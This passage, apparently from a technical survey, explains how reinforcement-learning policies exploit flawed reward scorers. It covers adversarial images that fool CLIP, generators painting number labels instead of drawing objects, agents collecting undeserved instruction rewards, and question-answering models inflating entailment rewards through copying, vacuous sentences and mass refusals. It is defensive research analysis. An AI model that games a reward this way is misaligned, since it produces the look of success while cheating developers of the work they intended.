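The best of these images was unrecognisable, but CLIP gave it a score of 0.55 for the caption "Mona Lisa", compared with 0.32 for the painting itself. The image that the gradient method produced for 25 classes also outscored, on average, 87% of real photographs in the other 975 classes, whose captions were not used in the search. A policy that learned to produce such an image could therefore submit it for almost any prompt, much as a language model could open every answer with the same memorised sentence.

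The modality gap makes this possible. Captions occupy one region of the space, so their vectors are similar to one another. If ten captions all had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, a vector pointing towards their average would have a cosine of 0.74 with every one of them. The image encoder places photographs in a separate region, so they are never near that average, but an image that resembles no photograph can be much closer to it.

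Freiberger and colleagues therefore tried moving the two regions closer together. They measured the vector between the average text embedding and the average image embedding, then shifted every embedding a quarter of that distance towards the other region. The existing images almost completely stopped working (fourth column of the table). But when the search used the shifted scores from the start, it found new images that outscored 39% to 63% of real photographs (last column). This second result is more relevant to training, because a policy always learns from whatever score the developer uses, including any defences.

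They also trained a classifier that recognised images of this kind, made from photographs, with 99% accuracy. The same reservation applies, because the search that made those images was not designed to get past the classifier. Newer encoders don't solve the problem either, since images made against BLIP and SigLIP also clearly outscored real photographs.

The evolutionary search is the most relevant to reinforcement learning because it had no access to gradients. A policy that writes text would almost never find a high-scoring string of nonsense by chance, but a search can improve an image gradually because small changes to a pattern can raise the score slightly. The ten-title search scored about 558,000 candidates (31 in each of 18,000 rounds), fewer than the 720,000 outputs that Zhang and colleagues sampled to train their Tibetan translator.

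However, the search could explore any picture its decoder could draw, with no penalty for moving away from natural images. An image generator starts out tending to draw recognisable things, and a KL penalty lowers its reward if it departs from that tendency. The result shows that a search can find these images from scores alone, within a realistic budget, but not that an ordinary training run would find them.

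### Encoders that ignore small changes

Another approach is to repair the encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained CLIP's image encoder so that small changes to a picture barely move its embedding. For each training image x, one of their methods looks for the change δ that does the most damage and then trains the new encoder φ to reduce it:

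max over δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The alteration δ changes each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels. The new encoder learns to give the altered image the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one.

To see what each encoder responds to, they started with a plain grey image and adjusted it along the gradient until its embedding matched that of a real picture. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable version of the picture with the retrained encoder. Following the gradient of the new score therefore moves an image towards visible content, which is what someone making images this way wants.

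They also measured the improvement on a test in which people had judged which of two images was more like a third. Ordinary CLIP encoders agreed with the human choice 82% to 87% of the time, but they were almost never right after small, deliberately harmful changes to the third image. The retrained encoders agreed 87% to 92% of the time on unaltered images and 65% to 82% under attack. Training for robustness normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it did on ImageNet and 13 other classification tasks, but it raised accuracy on this similarity test.

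This repair is also unlikely to correct mistakes about plainly visible things, because the new encoder is trained to copy the original's embeddings of unaltered pictures. If ordinary CLIP accepts a picture of the word "turtle" as a turtle, the retrained version probably will too.

### Writing the word instead of drawing the thing

CLIP responds strongly to writing in pictures. *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can distort a comparison between models that write programs to draw scientific figures from captions. An older design, AutomaTikZ, reads the caption as text, while TikZero first converts it into something like an image embedding. The updated AutomaTikZ scored 15.8 and TikZero 10.1 on similarity between figure and caption, multiplied by 100.

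Belouadi and colleagues suspected that AutomaTikZ was copying phrases from the caption into the figure. They replaced each letter of visible text with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, which made the words unreadable but left the drawing intact. The scores fell to 8.0 and 7.2, and a second version of TikZero scored 8.2. Almost all of AutomaTikZ's 57% lead had come from legible text.

Some text belongs in a figure, and the figures people drew for the same captions also lost about half of their score when scrambled. A model's drop should therefore be compared with the drop for good human examples, since a large drop alone doesn't prove cheating. GPT-4o's figures kept 42% of their score, against 51% for the human ones, which Belouadi and colleagues read as a sign that the model may copy too much.

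Neither model had trained on this score. If a developer had used it as a reward in GRPO, figures with more copied text would have had higher advantages, and the model would have learned to copy more. Something similar happened in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which trained Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise over 50 steps. The training method treats each step as an action and gives a reward only for the finished image.

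LLaVA, a language model that processes pictures through a CLIP image encoder, described each image in words. A second program then measured how well the description covered the prompt, and this measurement, not CLIP's cosine, was the reward. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

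The misspelling suggests that the policy learned to write labels gradually. It had no access to LLaVA's gradients and could not have produced a neat label at the first attempt. But if a vaguely legible "six" already makes LLaVA a little more likely to report six turtles, the policy can begin with letter-like smudges and improve them. Counting is difficult for the generator, and drawing seven turtles instead of eight may not change LLaVA's description. Averaging over augmented views would hardly prevent this, since large letters stay legible when shifted, resized and recoloured.

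A developer can adapt the scrambling test to ordinary images by painting over any writing in them and scoring each picture again. If the prompt didn't ask for writing and the score drops sharply, the reward came from the writing.

### Cartoons, oversaturated colours and deformed bodies

Black and colleagues had more success with prompts that paired one of 45 animals with one of three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator never drew that scene correctly. After it was trained on all the prompts together, its pictures matched the prompts much better, apparently because it had learned from the easier animals. The improvement extended to new animals and new activities, such as taking an exam.

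However, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, though the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Animals doing human things appear mostly in cartoons, so the generator may draw them best in that style. Or LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple drawing more easily than that of a photograph, so that cartoons get a higher reward for the same content. They didn't test which explanation was right, and changing the scorer would help only if it was the second.

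A reward that predicts how attractive people find an image pushed the generator in a similar direction. The scorer is a linear model that takes CLIP embeddings as input and was fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and training shifted the generator's output from realistic pictures to artistic drawings. The scorer accurately reflected the raters' taste, so whether the drawings count as reward hacking depends on whether the developer wanted photographs.

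Black and colleagues had no general solution to such drift, so they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one before the images deteriorated. In another experiment, they trained on one preference scorer and tracked a second that was not used in the reward. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second score began to fall before the generator had made 25,000 images. A second scorer can automate the choice of a stopping point, but only if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

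Since mid-2025, researchers have published more than 200 papers on applying GRPO to models that generate images, video, speech, 3D objects or robot actions. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys this work. For images, common rewards include PickScore and HPS, both CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. When reward hacking occurs, the score consistently keeps rising late in training while visible flaws appear, colours become oversaturated and every picture takes on the same style.

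One method in the survey, ArtifactReward, distinguishes over-stylised images from deformed ones, such as a person with a distorted body. Over-stylisation probably occurs because the scorer rates that look too highly, whereas deformation probably persists because the scorer doesn't detect it. ArtifactReward adds a second reward that takes account of visible flaws. This addresses deformation directly, but an over-stylised image may have no flaw to detect.

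Several other remedies deal with style. D²-Align looks for a direction in the scorer's embedding space along which high-scoring images cluster, and removes the component along it before computing the reward. DiverseGRPO sorts the images for each prompt into clusters and gives each image a bonus of λ divided by the size of its cluster, so an unusual image gets a larger bonus. This increased a measure of variety by 13% to 18% without lowering quality, but it doesn't correct the scorer and can reward an image that is unusual because it is bad.

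DDRL changes the penalty for moving away from the starting point by averaging over real images, using KL(p_data ‖ π). The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so a kind of image that the policy has stopped making barely affects it. Suppose the data and the starting model both contain equal numbers of photographs and cartoons, and the policy moves to 99% cartoons. Counting only this split, the usual penalty is 0.64, and it can't exceed 0.69 even if photographs vanish. DDRL's penalty is 1.61 and grows without limit as photographs disappear, so no finite gain in score can outweigh abandoning them completely.

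GARDO penalizes images for which the scorer's output is uncertain, on the theory that a policy finds inflated scores among images unlike the scorer's training data. GRPO caps each update using the ratio of new to old probabilities, with the cap centred on 1. In image generators, this ratio drifts below 1 during training, so the cap no longer works as intended, and GRPO-Guard recentres it. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving towards images the scorer overrates.

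### Agents scored against instructions

An agent in a game often gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal, and it may never get there by acting at random. A developer can use CLIP to reward its progress along the way. The developer writes a list of instructions, embeds the current instruction and what the agent has just done, and adds the cosine similarity of the two embeddings to the reward.

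Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that encouraging early results depended on simplified conditions. One such agent had succeeded at separate parts of the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but not at the whole game. Another had done well in a survival game after the agent's developers gave it access to the game's internal data and ready-made combinations of actions. In the unmodified game, it did no better than an agent that only looked for new experiences.

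Huang and colleagues tested two scorers, one based on the current frame and one based on the change over recent frames. They used three games: Montezuma's Revenge; Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; and Minigrid, where the agent must visit objects in a set order. Because the games don't look like photographs, they fine-tuned CLIP on expert play with matching instructions, using about 80,000 examples each for Crafter and Minigrid and 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

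They then spoiled correct pairs of behaviour and instruction by playing the frames backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, joining two tasks and swapping their order on one side, or cutting one task off. None of the resulting behaviour fulfilled its instruction, yet the scores stayed high. Text encoders are known to handle negation poorly. The insensitivity to order and completeness is worse for an agent, because most useful instructions have several steps. An agent told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" could earn nearly full reward for doing the maintenance first. The researchers had even included similar spoiled pairs in the fine-tuning as examples of mismatches, but this didn't fix the problem.

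Such errors do more harm because the two scorers move on to the next instruction once the reward for the current one totals 2.0, whether or not the agent has carried it out. An agent can therefore work through the list by collecting small, undeserved rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues' most important comparison is with an agent that ignores language and instead gets a *novelty reward* for observations it hasn't made before. Averaged over the three games, the agents with similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% below this agent. In Minigrid they scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 55.5 for the novelty-seeking agent and 24.9 for an agent with no extra reward, so the similarity reward lowered their scores there.

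Testing the scorers beforehand would not have predicted this. On held-out examples from Crafter, 98% of the behaviour that the scorers accepted was correct, but the agents trained on them still did much worse than an agent with no extra reward. The held-out examples resembled expert play, and a learning agent does many things that no expert would. Part of the loss in Crafter also came from the fixed list of instructions, which did not cover zombie attacks, so even a perfect scorer would have rewarded the wrong plan.

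### Why false positives hurt more than false negatives

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding wrong behaviour does more damage than failing to reward right behaviour. They treat the similarity reward as an estimate, h(s), of how much reward the agent can still expect from a state s of the game. The game gives a reward of 1 at the goal, multiplied by a discount γ for each step of delay, so the true value V*(s) of a state n steps from the goal is γⁿ. With γ at 0.95, a state 20 steps away has a value of 0.36. If the scorer wrongly accepts an instruction as complete, the estimate may be 0.77, as if the goal were only five steps away, even though the agent still has to go back and do what it skipped.

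They then use a known bound on how much a policy can lose by relying on such estimates. Leaving out constants and discounts, it is the sum of two averages:

E over π* of [V*(s) − h(s)] + E over π of [h(s) − Ṽ*(s)]

The first average is over the states the best policy π* would visit, and the second is over the states the current policy π visits. Ṽ* is the highest value any policy can reach when the reward includes the estimates.

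A false negative makes h too low and so increases the first average. This increase is limited because the best policy's path doesn't depend on what the current policy does. A false positive makes h too high and can increase the second average. The policy learns to go where the estimates are high, so it visits the overvalued states more often, which can increase the average further. If the estimates are *pessimistic*, meaning that in every state some action leads to at least the value h gives for that state, the second average can't be above zero, but a single false positive is enough to break this condition.

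This argument is about upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is greater. So Huang and colleagues also ran experiments in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated scorers that read the agent's position directly from the game. All the agents in the table below also received a novelty reward. The third column measures how quickly and how much they earned over all of training.

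| Simulated scorer | Agents reaching the goal | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.61 |
| Also pays a little for coming near the target | 73.3% | 0.18 |
| Pays for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.05 |

The agent that could earn rewards in any order kept following the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although the door needs a key. It would have earned more in total by completing every step, but it never did.

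Huang and colleagues count the agent with no scorer as the extreme case of false negatives, since it gets no credit for following any instruction. On that reading, missing every success hurt performance very little, while accepting some failures hurt it a great deal. But this comparison depends largely on the novelty reward. Without it, an agent with no scorer never reached the goal and one with the perfect scorer always did, so a scorer that misses every success is harmless only if the agent has some other way to make progress.

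They also compared the two errors more directly, by removing x% of the correct rewards in one version and adding small undeserved rewards to x% of the map in another. The undeserved rewards did more harm. But the map has many more locations than correct rewards, so the same x produces many more errors in the second version. The experiments are evidence that undeserved rewards are more harmful than missing ones, but they are weaker evidence of how much more harmful.

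Even with the perfect scorer, an agent without a novelty reward learned more slowly than the agent that only sought novelty (0.29 against 0.55), though it reached the goal every time. Its instructions were to use a ladder and a conveyor belt, while the novelty-seeking agent had found that it could jump straight to a rope. The error was in the specification, so improving the scorer would not fix it.

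### Paying once, and only above a threshold

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the running cosine reward with a one-time reward for each instruction. They measured the similarity of correct pairs of behaviour and instruction, and set a threshold q that about 90% of them exceed. The agent receives the reward when its similarity first passes q and then moves on to the next instruction, so it can no longer accumulate many small undeserved rewards.

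The threshold comes entirely from correct pairs, so it controls how much good behaviour the scorer misses. It offers no guarantee about how much bad behaviour gets through. For that reason they subtract a second term:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0)

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The second term, p, is the share of time steps at which the previous version of the policy reached the threshold for that instruction. If the scorer detects "climb the ladder" in 40% of all steps, it is probably responding to something other than climbing, and the reward drops to 0.6. For an instruction that it detects in 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98.

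The next table gives the results for the scorer that uses the current frame. The scores combine the agent's success rates on the separate instructions, so consistent progress raises them more than an occasional lucky run does.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
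| Single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Single payment minus p | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Single payment minus p, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The new reward works much better than the running cosine in Minigrid, where the abstract graphics gave CLIP the most trouble. In Crafter, subtracting p made the results worse, because the agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive and the formula treats frequent success as a sign of error.

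Huang and colleagues measure most of their gains against the original similarity reward, which is easy to beat. Comparing the last row with novelty alone better shows whether CLIP is worth using at all. In that comparison, adding language raised the score by about half in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in Minigrid and cut the score nearly in half in Crafter. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents were far from completing the game after 8 million frames of training.

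## Scoring by entailment

An entailment score is a classifier's probability that a premise supports a hypothesis. Unlike cosine similarity, it depends on which text is the premise. The classifier learns a task called *natural language inference* (NLI). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual three labels: given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction).

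### Choosing the premise

The score measures *faithfulness*, meaning how well a source document supports the output's claims, when the source is the premise and the output is the hypothesis. It measures compliance with a principle when the output is the premise and a statement about it is the hypothesis.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed the compliance arrangement for sorting texts into categories that the classifier had not seen in training. The label "anger" becomes the hypothesis "this text expresses anger". They wrote a second hypothesis from each label's dictionary definition, and accepted the label if the text entailed either hypothesis. Requiring both would be safer for a reward, since undeserved rewards tend to do more harm than missing ones. The method is still in use, for example in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*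 (2026).

Suppose a clinical guideline for the patient who asks about magnesium reads, "Some small trials of magnesium found fewer migraine attacks and others found no benefit." The table shows the labels a perfect classifier would give. The guideline is the premise in the second column, and the answer is the premise in the last two columns.

| Answer | Guideline → answer | Answer → "This answer admits uncertainty" | Answer → "This answer invents no source" |
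|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Entailment, except for "I am not sure" | Entailment | Neutral |
| Echo | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| Fabrication | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Hedged fabrication | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |

The faithfulness score catches the Harwick trial because nothing in the guideline supports it, but it would also reject a real trial that the guideline leaves out. It doesn't measure relevance, so "Some trials of magnesium were small" scores well although it hardly helps the patient. It also gives no credit for "I am not sure", because a guideline contains nothing about the model's confidence.

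If the compliance score measures only whether an answer admits uncertainty, a policy could earn the full reward by opening every answer with "I am an AI and may be mistaken." The classifier would correctly classify each answer as admitting uncertainty. The flaw is in the hypothesis, which doesn't specify what the answer should be uncertain about.

As the last column shows, even a perfect classifier gives credit only to the echo, which cites nothing, because the text of an answer can't establish whether a source exists. Penalizing answers that entail the opposite hypothesis, "This answer invents a source", doesn't help, because none of the four answers entails it and so none is penalized.

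A developer who has a source document can score each half of the principle with a different direction of entailment, using compliance to check that the answer admits uncertainty and faithfulness to check that it doesn't invent sources. Only the honest answer passes both checks, provided that the faithfulness check skips statements about the model's own confidence.

Long answers usually need a score for each sentence. In *Self-Correcting RAG*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare each sentence with several pieces of evidence. For each comparison, they take a weighted sum of the classifier's three probabilities, with a severe penalty for contradiction. They then keep the best result for each sentence and average these over the answer. A sentence that combines facts from two pieces of evidence may therefore get little credit, since neither piece supports all of it. They use the score to guide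 a search while the model is answering, not to train the model. They also measure faithfulness with RoBERTa-large-mnli, the same classifier that guides the search, so this measurement can't reveal the classifier's mistakes.

### What classifiers learned instead of inference

Early NLI classifiers did well partly because they could often infer the label from the hypothesis alone. For the largest datasets, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses, and it predicted the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI (MNLI). Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

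The workers' wording contained clues to the label. To write a contradiction, they often added "nobody", "never" or "nothing". To write an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI were therefore short and vague, and half of all hypotheses with five words or fewer were entailments.

A second shortcut uses both texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. This rule usually gives the right answer in MNLI, whose training data contain 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that break it. They wrote test pairs that break the rule, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The four classifiers they tested mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing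 would give 50%. BERT, the best model of the time, got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

Current models are much better at the inference itself, but they still benefit from the clues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on newly written pairs that none of them could have seen. On pairs written to avoid the best-known clues, the models were right 93% to 98% of the time. The researchers then deleted every noun, which leaves many pairs impossible for a person to label. The models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on pairs in the style of MNLI, compared with 37% to 57% on the pairs written to avoid the clues. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their advantage on the pairs written to avoid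 the clues.

New training data can contain the same clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels from the hypothesis alone in data written by language models. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, guessing labels from word overlap was right 57% of the time before filtering and 40% of the time on the hard subset that remained.

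How much a shortcut matters for a reward depends on which text the policy writes. In faithfulness scoring, the policy writes the hypothesis, so it can exploit both kinds of clue by writing short, vague sentences or reusing the source's words. In compliance scoring, the hypothesis is fixed, so clues in its wording affect all outputs in much the same way and give the policy little to exploit. The policy can still exploit word overlap by putting the hypothesis's words into its answer. *LIME* (2022) describes classifiers of the compliance type as relying heavily on lexical patterns, with large differences in accuracy between subject areas. An answer that says "It is important to admit uncertainty" might therefore be scored as compliant even if it doesn't admit any uncertainty.

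### A summarizer that became more truthful

Pasunuru and Bansal used an entailment reward for summaries in 2018 and found that very short sentences got misleadingly high scores. To correct for this, they multiplied the score by the summary's length divided by the reference's length. A summary half as long as its reference, with an entailment probability of 0.9, then earned 0.45. The factor has no upper limit, so it also rewards summaries for being longer than the reference. Pasunuru and Bansal limited this danger by continuing to train the model on human summaries at the same time.

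Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, dropped the reference and used the article itself as the premise. They trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from a collection called XSum. The reward came at the end of each summary:

r = log P(entailment | article, summary)

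Because of the logarithm, correcting the worst summaries raises the reward most. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. The classifier had 11 billion parameters, and its training data came from ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a version of T5 trained on the human summaries.

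XSum is a good test because models trained on it learn to invent things. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the text. Human raters found that the article supported only 23.6% of the summaries.

The next table compares the starting model with two trained versions. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the reference summary. For the last two columns, three raters judged each of 100 summaries and had to answer "no" if they found even a slight fault.

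| Model | Classifier finds entailment | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens | Article supports it (human) | Covers the main point (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| Weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |

The version with the weaker penalty also sampled its summaries at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole difference between the two versions.

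The classifier accepted far too many summaries after training, nearly 95% compared with the human raters' 57%. But the gap had been almost as large before training. The classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so nearly all of the increase in reward corresponded to a real improvement. ROUGE-1 fell, but this is not strong evidence against the improvement, because ROUGE-1 measures overlap with reference summaries that were mostly unsupported themselves. The raters also found the new summaries better at covering the main point.

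The same classifier helped much less without reinforcement learning. When Roit and colleagues removed the reference summaries that the classifier rejected and trained a model on the rest, raters judged 31.3% of its summaries to be supported.

Part of the improvement came from giving less information in the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the version with the stronger penalty in which a summary had changed and the classifier's output had flipped, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, as when "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13 it had replaced something specific with something more general.

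The classifier couldn't detect most of the remaining errors. Raters found 39 of 100 summaries from the best version unsupported, and 28 had a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts it had learned elsewhere.

One likely reason this run mostly succeeded is that the starting model made so many mistakes that removing them was an easy way to raise the reward. The task also left little room for padding, since each summary was a single sentence. The starting model could already pick out the main point, and the KL penalty helped preserve that skill. Model size also mattered. With the same settings, a T5 model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while the models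 with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed their summary length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty more effective against them.

They also compared their method with an earlier model trained on human comparisons of summaries, using Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection. The classifier found entailment in 99.4% of their summaries and 94.6% of the other model's. Because the classifier was also their reward, a fairer measure is Q², which checks facts by generating and answering questions. Their summaries scored 77.6 on Q², against 74.2 for the other model's. They also overlapped more with the references (36.6 against 33.7 on ROUGE-1) and were shorter (27 tokens against 37). An entailment reward can therefore do better on factual consistency without any new human labels, but no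 person compared the two models' summaries, so it is unknown which ones readers would prefer.

### Why copying raises a faithfulness reward

A longer answer gives the policy more ways to raise the score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using passages from a search. A 7-billion-parameter checker estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence of the answer, and the reward R was the share of sentences with a probability of at least 0.5.

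They call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and *authored* otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. The number of accepted sentences is n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives:

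R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward therefore rises with copying whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones. In a set of 131,087 human-labelled sentences, the passages failed to support 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. These rates give s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981, so an answer with a fifth of its sentences copied gets a reward of 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103, or 0.899. Raising the copied share to four fifths increases the reward by 0.06, to 0.960, without making the authored sentences any more reliable.

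These rates come from human labels, so a perfect checker would create the same incentive. The reward is misspecified because it measures how much of the answer the passages support, while the developer wants the model to write reliable sentences of its own. The checker is also biased toward wording that resembles the passages. Among authored sentences, it accepted 75% of those least like any sentence in the passages and 91% of those most like one.

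GRPO rescales reward differences within each group, so a difference as small as 0.06 can affect training. Even without training, choosing the best of eight answers by this reward increased copying for every model and every question set tested.

### Penalties that led to other shortcuts

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to maximize R. The table gives the results on ASQA, a collection of questions that need long answers. "Copying" is the percentage of words in copied runs. A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it with only the question as the premise, so it needs no evidence from the passages. Vacuous sentences are given as a percentage of the authored sentences that the checker accepts. Exact match is the percentage of correct short answers that appear in the model's answer.

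| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copying | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

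With GRPO alone, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers became much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% contained no authored sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, learned a different shortcut. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These received a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5. They are short and general, like the entailed hypotheses in the old datasets. Accepting them isn't necessarily an error, because if the question is about a song, it is usually true that a song was released.

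The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. The penalty was weak enough to allow such changes. At this run's β of 0.04, a reward difference of 0.06 between two answers can multiply the probability of the higher-scoring one, relative to the other, by about 4.5.

The copy penalty subtracted λ times the copied share of words from the reward. To remove any gain from copying, Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference in support between the sentences the model copied and those it wrote itself. Copying dropped to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of questions, typically with "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." Since the average reward was still 92, the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. A refusal copies nothing and makes only one claim, so it is a safe way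 to score well. Across all models and question collections, a separate judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47% of the questions refused under the copy penalty. Accepting a refusal in such a case is an error by the checker, so this shortcut exploits both a faulty specification and a faulty scorer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers instead of rewards. Pham and colleagues marked the answer with the higher R as better. Copying rose even when the two answers in every pair contained almost the same amount of copied text, probably because the checker also gives higher scores to wording that stays close to the passages.

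### Giving credit only for authored sentences

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose two answers each have two good authored sentences, but the third sentence is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two good sentences in the second answer. In samples from the untrained models, of the sentences it affected, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied ones and 76% of the *grounded* ones (authored sentences that the passages support and that are not vacuous).

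Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. A copied or vacuous sentence gets zero. Any other sentence gets

φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it and κ is the threshold of 0.5. A sentence with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.26 and one with 0.9 earns 0.85, so the policy gains by writing sentences that the checker is sure about. The advantage is then calculated as in GRPO, but over all the sentences in the group instead of over whole answers. If the checker is certain about the four good sentences in the example, each gets an advantage of +0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one get −1.41. A sentence that fails any of the tests always gets the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it directly.

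They call the method Authored-Sentence Credit and tested it with four models on five collections of questions, three of them absent from training. The share of authored sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. The models did not copy more, refuse more often or write more vacuous sentences in any of the 20 combinations of model and collection.

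Scoring by sentence also needed the tests for copying and vacuity. A version with neither test copied more than the untrained model in all 20 combinations. Removing only the vacuity test raised the error rate on one collection of expert questions from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The independent judge counted a sentence as an error only when it was almost certain, so its error rates are probably too low. A check by people is more convincing. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. The method made the answers more reliable, but people still found 24.8% of the later sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the earlier ones. When people compared 75 pairs of whole answers, they preferred the trained model's 22 times and the original's 12 times, with the rest tied. Judgments by two language models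 showed no overall difference in quality.

The copy test detects only identical runs of words, so a policy could pass it by changing every fourth word of a passage. This did not happen in these runs. Close paraphrases became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, but training lasted only one pass through 3,689 questions, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. With longer training, a policy might learn to pass the test this way.

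A sentence can earn credit without being relevant to the question. Asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, one trained model answered correctly and then explained that jackpot winners can choose 30 annual payments. That sentence has nothing to do with tax, but it earns credit because it is authored, informative and supported by the passage. Every model's answers on the three new collections became longer. When the main judge's comparison was adjusted for length, the trained models' answers won 49% of the time against the originals.

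The method rewards answering, which is its most serious limitation for a principle about honesty. Even a correct refusal gets no reward if the checker classifies it as vacuous. The original models mostly refused when the passages lacked the answer, but the trained models answered most of those questions. In these cases the judge preferred the refusal, and the trained models' answers won only 32% of comparisons. A developer who wants a model to say when it is unsure would have to reward correct refusals separately, which requires a way to tell whether the passages contain the answer.

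## Scoring with a language model as judge

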